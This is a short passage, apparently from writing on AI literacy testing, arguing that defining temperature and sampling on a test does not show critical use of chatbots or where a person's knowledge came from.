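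Someone can correctly define temperature and sampling on a test and still believe the first answer a chatbot gives. A high score also doesn't show whether the person learned from a course, their job or years of using chatbots, and a short lesson can supply only some of that experience.
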